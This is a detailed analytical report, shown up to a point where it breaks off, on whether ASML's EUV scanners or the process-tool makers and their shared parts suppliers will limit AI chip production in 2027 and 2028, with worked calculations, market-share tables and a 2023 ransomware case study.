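Immersion DUV scanners are a recent example of how Zeiss can hold ASML back. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of these machines than customers ended up wanting. Dassen said in July that this was why immersion shipments were low in the first half of 2026, though he expected much higher numbers in the second half. The shortfall came from a wrong forecast that took several months to correct, not from a permanent limit at Zeiss.

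Until 2028, ASML's own assembly space will probably limit EUV scanner output more than Zeiss's mirror production. After that, the Eindhoven campus will add space, and mirror production may matter more. How many mirrors Zeiss can make by then will depend partly on how much capacity ASML asks it to prepare over the next year or two.

### How many scanners a gigawatt needs

Patel uses the number of EUV scanners to estimate how much AI computing power chipmakers could produce. His calculation has five steps:

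1. The 55,000 3-nanometre wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in all.
2. The 5-nanometre and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A scanner that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 591,000 passes a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 scanners per gigawatt, which he rounds up to 3.5.
5. The 700 scanners he expects by 2030 could therefore supply chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres each year.

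The last step assumes that AI uses every scanner, which Patel says is unrealistic. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take only about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts. The three and a half scanners needed for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion.

Patel doesn't say how he divides the remaining 900,000 passes between 5-nanometre logic and DRAM. Even if the 5-nanometre wafers took 20 passes each, they would need only 120,000, leaving at least 780,000 for the 170,000 DRAM wafers, or about five passes per wafer. Memory accounts for about two-fifths of the total. Memory makers are adding EUV layers with each generation, often to replace several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure. If DRAM needed eight passes per wafer, a gigawatt would take nearly 2.6 million passes, and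 the number of scanners needed would rise by almost 30 percent.

Scanner speed makes a bigger difference. ASML rates its current low-NA model at 220 wafers an hour, or 230 in the latest configuration, about three times as fast as Patel assumes. The table shows his calculation at different speeds, assuming 2 million passes per gigawatt and scanners that run 90 percent of the time.

| Wafers per hour | Scanners per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 scanners |
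|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.4 | 207 |
| 150 | 1.7 | 414 |
| 220 | 1.2 | 607 |
| 330 | 0.8 | 911 |

Scanners seldom reach their rated speed in practice. The rating is based on a certain amount of light for each exposure, and some layers need more. Scanners also spend time on test wafers and repeat exposures, or stand idle between batches. Many scanners in use are older models with lower rated speeds. Patel says he left out speed improvements to keep the estimate simple, and that ASML has more than doubled the capabilities of its EUV scanners since the early models.

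So an average of 75 wafers an hour may be reasonable for the older scanners but looks too low for the fleet in 2030. Under ASML's plans, about 480 of the 780 scanners in place then will have shipped in 2026 or later. If those averaged 150 wafers an hour, about two-thirds of their rated speed, and the older 300 averaged 75, the whole fleet would average 121. A gigawatt would then need 2.1 scanners, and the fleet could support about 370 gigawatts a year if it made only AI chips.

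The same uncertainty affects how much capacity each year's shipments would support. The 85 scanners planned for 2027 would support another 25 gigawatts a year at 75 wafers an hour, or 50 gigawatts at 150. At the higher speed, though, each scanner would need twice as many etchers and deposition tools to keep up.

### The shortfall in 2027 and 2028

ASML's view of its own capacity changed quickly during 2026. In April, according to KSL, Fouquet promised shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". When an analyst asked in July whether 85 and 110 scanners would be enough, Fouquet said yes, but added that customers were still revising their plans. In *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, Sterling and Vifflin of Reuters reported that the expansion might ease concerns about lithography holding back AI.

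Three months later, Fouquet said planned supply would not fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028. Customers had kept raising their forecasts as they became more confident about AI spending, while ASML had not cut its plans. It sold 113 new lithography machines of all kinds in the third quarter, up from 86 in the second. Some customers were already asking to order scanners for 2029 and 2030. ASML has held off accepting those orders, partly because Dassen does not want to sell everything to the first customers who ask.

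Forecasts may exaggerate demand. A chipmaker that fears a shortage has a reason to ask for more scanners than it needs, although ASML now requires down payments large enough to discourage this. Some of the demand also comes from newcomers such as Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, which has yet to make a chip. Dassen said in July that ASML's expansion plans already took Terafab into account.

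TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect a lack of equipment to limit its expansion. In October, the day after ASML announced the shortfall, TSMC kept its 2026 spending plan at $60 billion to $64 billion. TSMC may have secured its scanners early, in which case the shortage would fall mainly on memory makers and smaller or later customers. It may also be planning to grow more slowly than AI companies would like.

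Fab space was also an obstacle in early 2026. Dassen mentioned unfinished fabs in January, and an analyst on the July call described clean-room space as a major constraint for the year but expected more space in 2027 and 2028. If the analyst is right, the scanner shortfall will arrive just as chipmakers have more room to install equipment of every kind.

Fouquet's statement means that demand for EUV scanners will exceed supply in both years if customers' forecasts hold, but he did not say by how much. If customers wanted 130 scanners in 2028 and ASML could ship 110, for example, the ratio of demand to supply would be 1.18, and an etcher or deposition tool with a ratio of 1.25 would limit output first.

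## When process-tool makers can replace one another

Chipmakers approve a machine for one step of one process, after their engineers have shown that it makes good chips there. So although several companies sell etchers, a fab that can't get enough from one maker may not be able to buy them from another. Even a rival that sells hundreds of etchers a year may have none that the fab can use at the step where it is short. The first premise of the claim depends on fabs being able to switch makers.

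### Adding makers together

Suppose four etch makers of equal size each plan to raise output by 40 percent next year, but one of them doesn't grow. If every fab can use any maker's etchers, total output grows by 30 percent, the average of 40, 40, 40 and zero.

Now suppose each maker is the only approved supplier of a different etch step, and every wafer needs all four steps. Three steps gain 40 percent more capacity and the fourth gains none. The number of wafers that can get through all four grows by 0 percent, and the other three makers' new machines stand idle. If maker *i* has a share *s* of the class and grows by *g*, the two results are

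$$G_{\text{substitutes}} = \sum_i s_i\,g_i \qquad\qquad G_{\text{sole suppliers}} = \min_i g_i$$

With two approved makers at each step, the result falls in between. If the stalled maker and one rival each supply half of a step's tools, that step's capacity grows by 20 percent, and so does the fab's output.

Sole sourcing does less harm when chipmakers choose different suppliers. Suppose four equal chipmakers each buy all their etchers from a different company. If one etch toolmaker stalls, its customer stops growing, but the other three grow by 40 percent, so world output still rises by 30 percent. The worst case requires either one toolmaker that supplies every chipmaker or one chipmaker that dominates its market. Advanced logic is close to the second case because TSMC makes most of it. If TSMC has approved only one toolmaker for a step, that toolmaker can hold back the world's supply of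 accelerators even if Samsung and Intel use another. Memory is less exposed because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all make DRAM in large volumes.

Relying on sole suppliers also makes a shortfall more likely. If a process depends on five sole suppliers, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting its expansion plan, the chance that all five succeed is only 33 percent (0.8⁵). With two approved makers at each step, either of which could supply the whole step, the chance would be 82 percent. This is an overestimate, because a maker with half the orders can seldom double its output at short notice.

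The 33 percent estimate may be too low. Three companies might supply the tools for all five steps, and if each company meets or misses all its plans together, the chance that all the plans are met rises to 51 percent. Missing a plan also doesn't always matter. A toolmaker that aimed for 40 percent growth and achieved 32 percent would still exceed the 30 percent increase in EUV scanners that ASML plans for 2027, though not the 45 percent increase in those scanners' wafer capacity.

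### Steps with several makers

Etching, chemical vapour deposition and wet cleaning have the most competition. Besides the better-known makers, Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025) names Hitachi as a rival in etching, Semes in wet cleaning and the Korean company Wonik IPS in some kinds of deposition. Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp* ranks Lam first in etching and a clear second in deposition.

Etching divides into conductor etch, which cuts silicon and metals, and dielectric etch, which cuts insulators. Lam sells separate machine families for each. Recent public figures rarely give shares for each type, and even those would hide large differences between individual etching steps. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026) puts Tokyo Electron's share of all dry etching at 23 percent in 2025. According to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report*, the company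 has a commanding share of interconnect etch, which mostly cuts trenches for wiring into insulating films. But it had no share of channel-hole etch, which drills the deep holes in 3D NAND, the flash memory used for storage.

Tokyo Electron has no competitors at another step, according to the flash report. In gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC introduced at 2 nanometres, the gate wraps around stacked sheets of silicon. An isotropic etcher, which cuts equally in all directions, removes the material between the sheets to make room for the gate. Envalith puts Tokyo Electron's share of this step at 100 percent. Its share of etching is therefore 0, 23 or 100 percent, depending on which etchers you count.

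Tokyo Electron commissioned both Envalith reports, and toolmakers tend to cite their share of the markets they lead. In 2022, for example, Applied Materials advertised a share of more than 50 percent in electron-beam systems for checking wafers, while KLA dominated metrology and inspection as a whole (Castellano 2026, *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*). Tokyo Electron's 100 percent figure may likewise cover only a narrowly defined step, or only the chipmakers already in production. Even if the step is narrow, a shortage of tools for it can stop a fab.

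### Steps with one or two main makers

Fewer deposition toolmakers can replace one another than their number suggests, because one deposition method often can't do the work of another. Atomic layer deposition can evenly coat deep or hidden surfaces that chemical vapour deposition coats thinly or not at all. ASM International's *Annual Report 2025* estimates the company's share of single-wafer atomic layer deposition at more than 55 percent. Lam and Wonik IPS also compete in atomic layer deposition, but not necessarily for the same films.

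ASM International also ranks second in epitaxy, where it and Applied Materials are the main toolmakers for advanced logic. ASM International says its share of epitaxy layers rose from 22 to 33 percent as chipmakers moved to gate-all-around transistors. A share of layers doesn't imply that the companies' machines are interchangeable. If ASM International's tools grow a third of the layers on a wafer and a rival's tools grow the rest, a shortage at either company holds up the wafer.

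Sputtering, the usual form of physical vapour deposition, has a similar problem. MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Processing Equipment Market Growth 2025-2031* lists Applied Materials, ULVAC and Evatec as the dominant makers, without giving their shares. Yet at TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, one important sputtering step probably has only one supplier. Koch and Patel write in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory, CFET* (2025) that TSMC "almost certainly" makes its tungsten gate contacts on an Applied Materials machine that cleans the wafer, sputters on a thin tungsten liner and fills the rest by chemical vapour deposition, all without breaking the vacuum.

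A rival with an excellent sputtering chamber would therefore have to match the cleaning and filling too. TSMC could presumably return to an older kind of contact, but its chips would be slower. Koch and Patel report that the new contacts made a test circuit more than 6 percent faster.

Tokyo Electron's position in coater/developers is closer to ASML's in EUV. Envalith puts its 2025 share at 91 percent.

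KLA leads the market for metrology and inspection tools. *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (Castellano, 2026) puts its share at 73.8 percent in 2025, up from 72.6 percent in 2024, with Applied Materials second at 9.8 percent. Henry Fund (2026), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts KLA's share at about 60 percent, probably because it defines the market differently. KLA likely has a larger share of optical wafer inspection, which uses light to find defects, than of metrology and inspection as a whole, because Applied Materials and Hitachi High-Tech are strongest in electron-beam machines. According to StatementDog, KLA said in January 2026 that it was gaining share in both optical and electron-beam inspection.

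The Japanese company Lasertec has a near-monopoly on machines that inspect EUV masks, according to The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide to the industry. KLA also makes mask inspection machines, but a fab can't assume they could replace Lasertec's for EUV masks.

Market shares roughly indicate how well rivals could make up for a market leader's shortfall. If a company with share *s* delivers 10 percent fewer tools than customers expected, its rivals must raise their combined output by a fraction 0.1*s*/(1 − *s*) to fill the gap.

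| Equipment | Maker and share | Extra output needed from all rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etchers | Tokyo Electron, 23% | 3% |
| Single-wafer atomic layer deposition | ASM International, over 55% | at least 12% |
| Metrology and inspection | KLA, 60–74% | 15–28% |
| Coater/developers | Tokyo Electron, 91% | about 100% |
| Isotropic etchers for gate-all-around | Tokyo Electron, 100% | no rivals |

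These percentages are best cases because they assume every rival's tool works at every step in the row. The etch figure would also be higher if Lam were the company in trouble.

### Why a fab can't quickly switch

A process tool runs a recipe of settings such as gas flow, pressure, temperature, plasma power and time. An etch recipe that cuts a perfect trench in one company's chamber won't cut the same trench in another's, because the gas, heat and plasma spread differently. Engineers have to develop a new recipe, and they may also have to adjust the steps before and after the etch.

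Even nominally identical machines differ enough to cause trouble, and switching to a different company's machine is a much bigger change. *Embracing Chaos* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) describes fabs that test a mask on several EUV scanners and then run it only on the one that gives the best results. Fabs may also use a particular measuring machine only for certain layers, even though the same factory built others of the same type. When features are only a few atoms in size, the uncertainty of the measuring tools alone can account for more than a quarter of the permitted error.

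The rival usually starts with tests in its own laboratory or with a single machine at the chipmaker's site. ASM International says customers choose its systems this way. Even if the film or trench looks right, the chipmaker still has to finish some wafers and test the chips, because a small change at one step can cause a fault many steps later. A wafer may take two and a half months to go through a large fab, so three consecutive rounds of trials would take more than seven months, and the rival would still have to build the machines. Engineers can save time by running test wafers through only a few steps, but they can't skip the full trials.

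Lam Research says qualifying new equipment is a "substantial investment" for a chipmaker, which generally keeps its chosen supplier for a given application and process generation as long as the machines perform as specified. Other toolmakers describe the same practice, calling the approved machine the tool of record and the approved process the process of record. Envalith says Tokyo Electron holds such positions in making DRAM capacitors and the connections in high-bandwidth memory, both of which AI accelerators need.

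Chipmakers choose tool suppliers well before production. ASM International won important tool selections for the 1.4-nanometre generation in 2025. It expects chipmakers to start equipping pilot lines in the second half of 2026 and to begin volume production in 2027 and 2028. So if orders surge in 2027, chipmakers will already have chosen suppliers for many steps in the fabs they want to expand.

Several chipmakers may also end up with the same supplier because, according to Lam Research, they tend to copy the equipment that research institutes used to develop a process. Copying makes a new process easier to get working, but it also makes one toolmaker's delay more likely to affect several chipmakers at once.

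### When a second maker is worth approving

In normal times, a second approved maker helps a chipmaker bargain over prices and protects it if a supplier fails. But the chipmaker's engineers then have to maintain two recipes and explain any differences between the resulting chips. A mistake that spoils one 25-wafer carrier costs about $544,000, based on Castellano's figure of about $21,760 for a 3-nanometre TSMC wafer.

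In a shortage, a fab can gain from using a rival toolmaker's machines even if they ruin some of the chips. Take a fab that could make 50,000 of these wafers a month but has only enough tools for 45,000 at one step. It loses about $109 million of sales a month. If a rival's machines could process the other 5,000 wafers but ruined a tenth of the chips on them, the fab would still gain about $98 million a month, before its other costs. Even a long and costly approval would soon pay for itself, provided the rival had machines to sell. But a fab that starts the approval work when the shortage arrives may have to wait most of a year for those sales.

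Chipmakers seldom publish lists of approved machines, so it is hard to tell how often they already have a second maker in place. Dual sourcing is a standard precaution and is probably common at steps where several makers offer similar tools. Market shares are not conclusive evidence of switching. Tokyo Electron's share of etching fell by 0.9 percentage points in its latest financial year, but Envalith attributes this mainly to a different mix of customers and to delivery delays caused by regulation. Tokyo Electron's customers may not have replaced any of its machines with a rival's.

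There is better evidence that toolmakers can enter each other's markets over several years. ASM International raised its share of leading-edge epitaxy from 12 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in 2024, and in 2025 it won its first epitaxy order for DRAM. Tokyo Electron is trying to enter channel-hole etch with a machine that works at very low temperatures. Envalith reports that the machine etches 2.5 times as fast as conventional systems and that sales would start in 2026. ASM and Tokyo Electron already made related machines, knew the customers and had engineers near their fabs, so they were much better placed than a newcomer.

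Chinese toolmakers have gained ground at home for a different reason. After the retreat of foreign suppliers that TechInsights describes, Chinese chipmakers had to approve local machines or do without. This suggests that chipmakers elsewhere could also approve new suppliers faster if they had to. It is less clear that Chinese machines would help make the most advanced chips. Tokyo Electron's chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, expects his company's lead over Chinese rivals to widen, partly because it works so closely with contract chipmakers (Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025)). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but chipmakers choose their tools years ahead, so early access to their plans is a real advantage.

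Past entrants have gained share slowly compared with what a sudden boom would require. Suppose customers want 30 percent more of one class of tool next year, and the leader, with 60 percent of the market, can't increase output. Its rivals would have to produce 75 percent more, raising their combined share from 40 to 54 percent in a single year. ASM International's share of epitaxy rose by about three points a year. Its competitors could still deliver, so rivals would probably gain share faster in a shortage, but gaining 14 points in a year would still be hard.

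### Which process tools have usable alternatives

Makers of wet cleaning tools and many chemical vapour deposition tools come closest to being able to replace one another. Several established companies make these tools, and no public evidence suggests that any one of them is the only supplier for a step that every advanced wafer needs. The same is true of much etching equipment, especially in memory, where different chipmakers can rely on different toolmakers. But etchers are not all interchangeable, because spare channel-hole etchers can't do the isotropic etching that a 2-nanometre transistor needs.

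In atomic layer deposition, epitaxy and leading-edge sputtering, toolmakers compete mainly when a chipmaker designs a new process. Once the chipmaker has chosen its tools, each critical film may have only one tool supplier until the next generation, two or three years later. The supply of these tools could adapt to a boom that lasts five years, but not easily to one that arrives within twelve months.

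Coater/developers fail the test, but their supply may still keep up with that of scanners, because a single maker can expand quickly if its machines are easier to build. Fabs normally connect each scanner to its own coater/developer, so Tokyo Electron has to expand at roughly ASML's pace. Envalith reports that Tokyo Electron expects its coater/developer revenue to grow by more than 50 percent in the year to March 2027, though some of that may come from higher prices. Tokyo Electron's lead times across all products had also fallen from four or five months to three or four, while customers wait more than a year for an EUV scanner.

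Fabs can't skip an etch step, but they can inspect fewer wafers for a while and accept finding some faults later. It is uncertain how much inspection they would cut, since newer chips need more checking. Henry Fund expects inspection and metrology to grow from 7.4 percent of equipment spending in 2025 to 9 percent in 2030, while total spending rises from $133 billion to $210 billion. Inspection and metrology spending would then grow by 92 percent, compared with 58 percent for all equipment, and most of the orders would go to KLA.

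Demand for EUV mask inspection depends more on the number of masks than on the number of wafers. A 5-nanometre design uses about 81 masks by Patel and Ahmad's count, and only some are for EUV. A fab that ran 50 such designs a year would need about 4,000 masks but might process 600,000 wafers. If AI companies wanted twice as many copies of the same few chips, fabs would need some duplicate masks and more frequent checks, but probably not twice as many of Lasertec's machines.

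Having many process-tool makers therefore offers limited protection against shortages for a chipmaker trying to expand 2-nanometre production in the next year or two. The chipmaker would depend on Tokyo Electron for nearly all its coater/developers and apparently for isotropic etching, probably on Applied Materials for gate contacts, and on KLA for most of its inspection. If Tokyo Electron ran short of isotropic etchers, the chipmaker could not finish more wafers even if Lam doubled its output of every other kind of etcher.

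## Parts suppliers that toolmakers share

To double its output of etchers, Lam would need twice as many parts, and it buys many of them from companies that also supply its rivals. Applied Materials and Lam assemble their machines from thousands of parts bought around the world, according to *Why Semiconductor Equipment Suppliers Are Crushing Their Customers in 2026* (Castellano, 2026). The claim's second premise, that toolmakers can expand without competing for the same inputs, fails if they all need more of a part whose makers can't meet the demand.

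### What goes into an etcher

The most important parts here are subsystems, units that toolmakers buy from suppliers and that each do a complete job inside a tool. An etcher works in a near-vacuum, so pumps empty its chamber and a valve controls the pressure. A gas delivery system feeds in reactive gases in exact proportions. A radio-frequency (RF) power supply then turns the gas into plasma by driving a rapidly alternating electric field through it. A ceramic plate holds the wafer in place with static electricity, and robots carry wafers in and out. Deposition tools use much of the same equipment, although some don't need plasma.

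| Subsystem | Some of the makers |
|---|---|
| RF power supplies | MKS, Advanced Energy, Comet, Daihen, Kyosan, Trumpf |
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards, Ebara, Pfeiffer Vacuum, Kashiyama |
| Vacuum valves | VAT, KITZ SCT, V-Tex |
| Gas delivery | Ultra Clean, Ichor, Fujikin, Horiba, MKS |
| Ceramic parts | CoorsTek, Kyocera, NTK, Shinko, Toto |
| Wafer-handling robots | Brooks, Rorze, Yaskawa, Hirata |

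Yole Group's *Semiconductor Equipment Subsystems Market Monitor* (2026) covers more than 200 suppliers, but toolmakers have far fewer to choose from for any one part. The American companies MKS and Advanced Energy lead in RF power supplies, and the Swiss company VAT dominates vacuum valves. MKS (2026) told investors that it had the leading share of RF power for high-aspect-ratio dielectric etching, which makes very deep, narrow holes in insulating films.

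Castellano notes that a subsystem is hard to replace once a toolmaker has designed it into a machine. A different power supply may change the plasma slightly, so engineers have to adjust the recipe and the chipmaker may want to test the result. Some parts are not shared at all. Lam, for example, owns Silfex, which makes silicon parts for etch chambers.

### Three expansion plans and one supply of parts

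Suppose three companies built a total of 1,000 etchers last year, and each etcher needs two power supplies. All three plan to grow by 40 percent, to a total of 1,400 etchers, which would need 2,800 power supplies. But the makers of power supplies can raise their output by only 15 percent, from 2,000 to 2,300. The three companies can therefore build only 1,150 etchers, 15 percent more than last year.

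Competing for parts only changes who gets them. If the largest company secures all 1,400 power supplies it wants, it can build 700 etchers. The other two companies then share the remaining 900, enough for 450 etchers, or 10 percent fewer than they built last year.

The earlier formula for interchangeable makers therefore needs an upper limit. If *g* is now each maker's planned growth and the supply of part *k* can grow by *h*, the class as a whole grows by

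$$G = \min\left(\sum_i s_i\,g_i,\ \min_k h_k\right)$$

This assumes that every maker's tools use the same parts in the same numbers, and that nobody has any in stock. Stocks can hide a shortage for a while. If the three companies started with 500 power supplies, three months' worth, they could build all 1,400 etchers in the first year. Even if supply then grew by another 15 percent, to 2,645, they could build only about 1,320 etchers in the second year, 6 percent fewer than in the first.

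Having several toolmakers also gives less protection against bad luck if they share a supplier. If each of three toolmakers had an independent 20 percent chance of missing its plan, the chance that all three missed would be 0.8 percent. An additional 10 percent chance of a power-supply shortage that held back all three would raise that to nearly 11 percent.

### Why parts makers hesitate to expand

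When chipmakers order more tools than they need, orders for parts can be inflated even more. Suppose a chipmaker wants 20 etchers and has approved machines from two companies. It reserves 20 from each, planning to cancel whichever order would arrive later. If each etcher needs two power supplies, each toolmaker orders 40, so the parts makers receive orders for 80 when only 40 are needed. If each toolmaker also places its full order with two parts makers, the total reaches 160.

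In practice, deposits and cancellation fees keep orders from being inflated this much. But a parts maker can't easily tell how much of its order book reflects real demand, and it may build a factory just before customers cancel. Early orders cause a similar problem. TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix were considering ordering equipment sooner to be sure of getting it. Even if they bought no more machines in total, their suppliers would see orders jump and then drop off.

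Parts makers have good reason to fear a slump. According to Castellano, Ichor and Ultra Clean earn most of their revenue from one or two customers, and subsystem suppliers' sales often fall further than toolmakers' sales in a downturn. One reason is that toolmakers use up their stocks of parts. If a toolmaker that holds three months of parts cuts production by 20 percent, it needs 20 percent fewer parts for the year. It can also shrink its stock by a fifth, which reduces its orders by another 5 percent of a normal year's use.

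Parts makers also lose less than toolmakers in a shortage. If a $5 million etcher is delayed by a missing $50,000 power supply (both prices are hypothetical), the toolmaker has a hundred times as much revenue at stake as the supplier. The toolmaker would gladly pay its supplier to keep some spare capacity, but the supplier has little reason to pay for it alone.

Better forecasts can narrow this gap. Applied Materials said in its *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that its largest customers were making longer-term commitments and giving it rolling eight-quarter forecasts so that its supply chain could prepare. MKS also says customers are sharing their plans much further ahead than usual. Forecasts can still count the same demand twice, because two chipmakers may each expect to win the same order for AI chips, so commitments backed by money are more reliable.

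Forecasts can also be too low. Castellano reports that in February 2026 the investment bank Needham expected equipment spending to grow by 15 to 20 percent that year. SEMI's July forecast implied 23 percent, and Lam's sales grew even faster. A parts maker that had hired only enough people to meet Needham's forecast would have been short of workers within months.

### Signs of a parts shortage in 2026

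In August 2026 TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade publication ijiwei, reported that imported RF power supplies could take as long as 24 months to arrive. A toolmaker that ordered one then might not be able to finish its machine until August 2028.

That same month, however, MKS chief executive John Lee described the company's own lead times as "still kind of normal". Both accounts could be true. Ijiwei was probably describing the wait for Chinese buyers, who face export restrictions and may be served after larger American and Japanese customers. Twenty-four months is also the longest wait it mentions. Even in China the effect on finished tools was limited, since TrendForce puts the lead time for AMEC's etchers at about nine months. AMEC must have had power supplies in stock, ordered them early or bought some from Chinese makers.

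Lam's warning in October is better evidence of a problem outside China. EconoTimes reports that Lam said shortages of some components and clean-room space could keep the industry from meeting demand. The report does not name the components, and Lam still forecast higher sales for the December quarter. Yole Group also describes tighter supply, longer lead times and hiring difficulties among makers of subsystems and components.

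Yole's sales figures don't show whether parts are limiting the supply of tools. In the first quarter of 2026, subsystem sales rose 9.9 percent and spending on wafer equipment rose 9.6 percent. Parts makers may have been keeping up with demand, but the two figures would also move together if parts were the limit, because toolmakers can't ship machines without parts.

A shortage of one part can even reduce sales of the others, because a toolmaker with plenty of power supplies but no valves has no reason to buy more power supplies. *What MKS (MKSI) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that Lee saw little sign of supply constraints in MKS's forecast for the end of the year. But Lee acknowledged that if other suppliers ran short of critical parts, customers might be unable to finish their tools, and MKS would then ship less too.

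### The 2023 ransomware attack on MKS

On 3 February 2023 MKS discovered a ransomware attack, in which malicious software typically locks a company's files until it pays. The attack disrupted MKS's vacuum and photonics divisions, including their ability to process orders and ship products (*MKS optimistic on $200M ransomware recovery*, 2023). MKS had expected about $1 billion in sales that quarter but reported $794 million (MKS, 2023). Its semiconductor sales fell 39 percent from the previous quarter to $309 million, though a weakening market may explain part of the drop.

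Thirteen days after MKS discovered the attack, Applied Materials said in its *Q1 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that a cybersecurity incident at a supplier would reduce its sales by about $250 million in the quarter from February to April. That was nearly 4 percent of the sales it would otherwise have forecast. Applied Materials did not name the supplier, but Bloomberg's *Applied Materials’ Sales Shortfall Linked to Cyberattack at MKS* (2023) identified MKS as the likely one. Applied Materials expected to recover all the lost sales, most of them in the following quarter.

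Most of the expected shortfall never happened. Applied Materials had forecast sales of about $6.4 billion after subtracting the $250 million, but it sold $6.63 billion, almost exactly what it would have forecast without the attack. In its *Q2 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), the company said it had "mitigated most" of the problem, but it did not say how, or how much revenue it had still lost or deferred.

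Applied Materials probably had enough inventory to keep some production going while MKS restored its systems. It reported $6.1 billion of inventory at the end of January, equal to about five months of its production costs (Applied Materials, 2023). That total includes finished and half-built machines as well as parts, so the company had less than five months' supply of any particular part.

The attack also came at a fortunate time, when MKS's factories had room to catch up. MKS forecast second-quarter sales of $980 million, which included most of the roughly $200 million it expected to recover from sales delayed by the attack, so new demand must have been closer to $800 million. The delayed sales equaled about 19 days of normal business. In a boom, a parts maker with only 5 percent spare capacity would need about a year to make up that much output.

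The attack is therefore good evidence that toolmakers can survive a few weeks without a major supplier when demand is weak, but not that they could cope with a supplier that grows too slowly for two years. Over that long, their stocks would run out and they would have no quiet period in which to catch up.

### How quickly parts makers can expand

Even so, parts makers can probably expand more easily than Zeiss, which makes the optics for fewer than 100 EUV scanners a year. The 1,910 etchers in the earlier ten-fab example would need 3,820 power supplies at two per etcher. The real number could be several times higher, because many etchers have several chambers, each with its own power supplies. At these volumes, a company can justify a production line and train people to do one part of the work.

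The parts supplier MKS opened a factory in Penang, Malaysia, in the second quarter of 2026 and had begun shipping from it by August. MKS said it did not need the factory to meet that year's demand and was preparing it for 2027. With the factory full, MKS expects to support $200 billion to $250 billion a year of spending on wafer fab equipment. A quarter earlier, it had planned for $180 billion to $200 billion, and it raised the estimate by rearranging production.

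By November, according to Edgeman, MKS was preparing for a market of almost $300 billion in 2028 and planned to add capacity in North America and Europe as well. Spending would have to grow by about 39 percent a year to reach that level from the mid-$150 billions expected for 2026, faster than the 30 percent or so that ASML plans for EUV scanners. Higher tool prices could account for some of the difference, and MKS still has to carry out its plan, but its power supplies don't look like the part that will limit the supply of etchers.

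MKS's recent growth supports this. Its semiconductor revenue rose from about $466 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $638 million in the third, and the company expects $700 million in the fourth, which would be 50 percent more than in the first.

Expanding a parts supplier's capacity is also cheap compared with buying scanners. MKS plans to spend 4 to 5 percent of its 2026 revenue on factories and equipment, or roughly $210 million to $260 million, which is less than the price of one EUV scanner. If toolmakers or chipmakers knew which part was about to run short, they could easily afford to help its maker expand.

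Toolmakers can also change suppliers. Edgeman reports that MKS recently replaced another company as the supplier of a type of power unit for conductor etching. Lee expected the win to become significant, which suggests that such changes happen gradually as toolmakers introduce new designs. They would do little to relieve a sudden shortage.

MKS is large and sells to several industries, so it can take more risk than Ichor or Ultra Clean. A small company that makes one ceramic part may have less money and less information about future demand, and toolmakers may not notice that it is falling behind until a shortage of its parts delays their machines. Hiring is also difficult because the parts makers all need more staff at the same time.

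### Parts makers that also supply ASML

Some of these suppliers serve ASML too. MKS sells optical and photonic equipment for lithography, including EUV, and for metrology and inspection. The 2023 attack disrupted its photonics division and one other, so a single failure threatened supplies for both scanners and process tools. Edwards makes pumping systems for the vacuum that EUV scanners need. Trumpf makes RF power supplies as well as the powerful lasers for ASML's light source.

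Scanner parts are often specialised, so a supplier can't take a pump meant for an etcher and send it to ASML. But if the two kinds of pump share workers, factory space or smaller components, a shortage of any of these could affect both, and the supplier would have to decide whose orders to fill first.

If pumps ran short, ASML would probably be among the first customers supplied. It needs pumps for only about 85 scanners in 2027, while process-tool makers need them for thousands of machines. ASML also has more to lose from a delay, since one missing pump could hold up a whole scanner, and it could afford to pay extra for prompt delivery. Process-tool makers would then bear most of the shortage, and fabs could receive their scanners on schedule but have too few etchers to go with them.

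## Whether competing toolmakers expand faster than a sole supplier

Even with plenty of parts, toolmakers have to decide to build more machines. The claim's third premise is that Lam, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and KLA will choose to expand at least as fast as ASML. An impatient customer might leave them for a rival, which gives them a reason to hurry that ASML lacks. But ASML has its own reasons to expand, and its EUV output has grown about as fast as their output in 2026.

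### Why competition might speed up expansion

Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century French mathematician, devised the classic model of how much companies choose to make. In his model, extra output lowers the price for everyone. A company with no rivals bears the whole cost of that, so it makes less than several competing companies would make between them. If the price falls steadily as output rises and *n* companies have the same costs, their total output is

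$$Q_n = \frac{n}{n+1}\,Q^*$$

where *Q*\* is the output at which the price would just cover the cost of one more machine. If *Q*\* is 1,000 machines a year, one company makes 500 and four rivals make 800.

Now suppose higher demand raises *Q*\* to 1,500. The single company makes 750 machines and the four rivals together make 1,200, so output rises by 50 percent in both cases. In this model, competition gives customers more machines but not faster growth, and the third premise is about growth.

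Competition can speed up growth when toolmakers don't know whether a boom will last. Let *p* be the chance that it lasts, *C* the loss from an idle factory if it doesn't, and *L* the profit a toolmaker gives up if the boom lasts and it hasn't expanded. Expanding pays on average if

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

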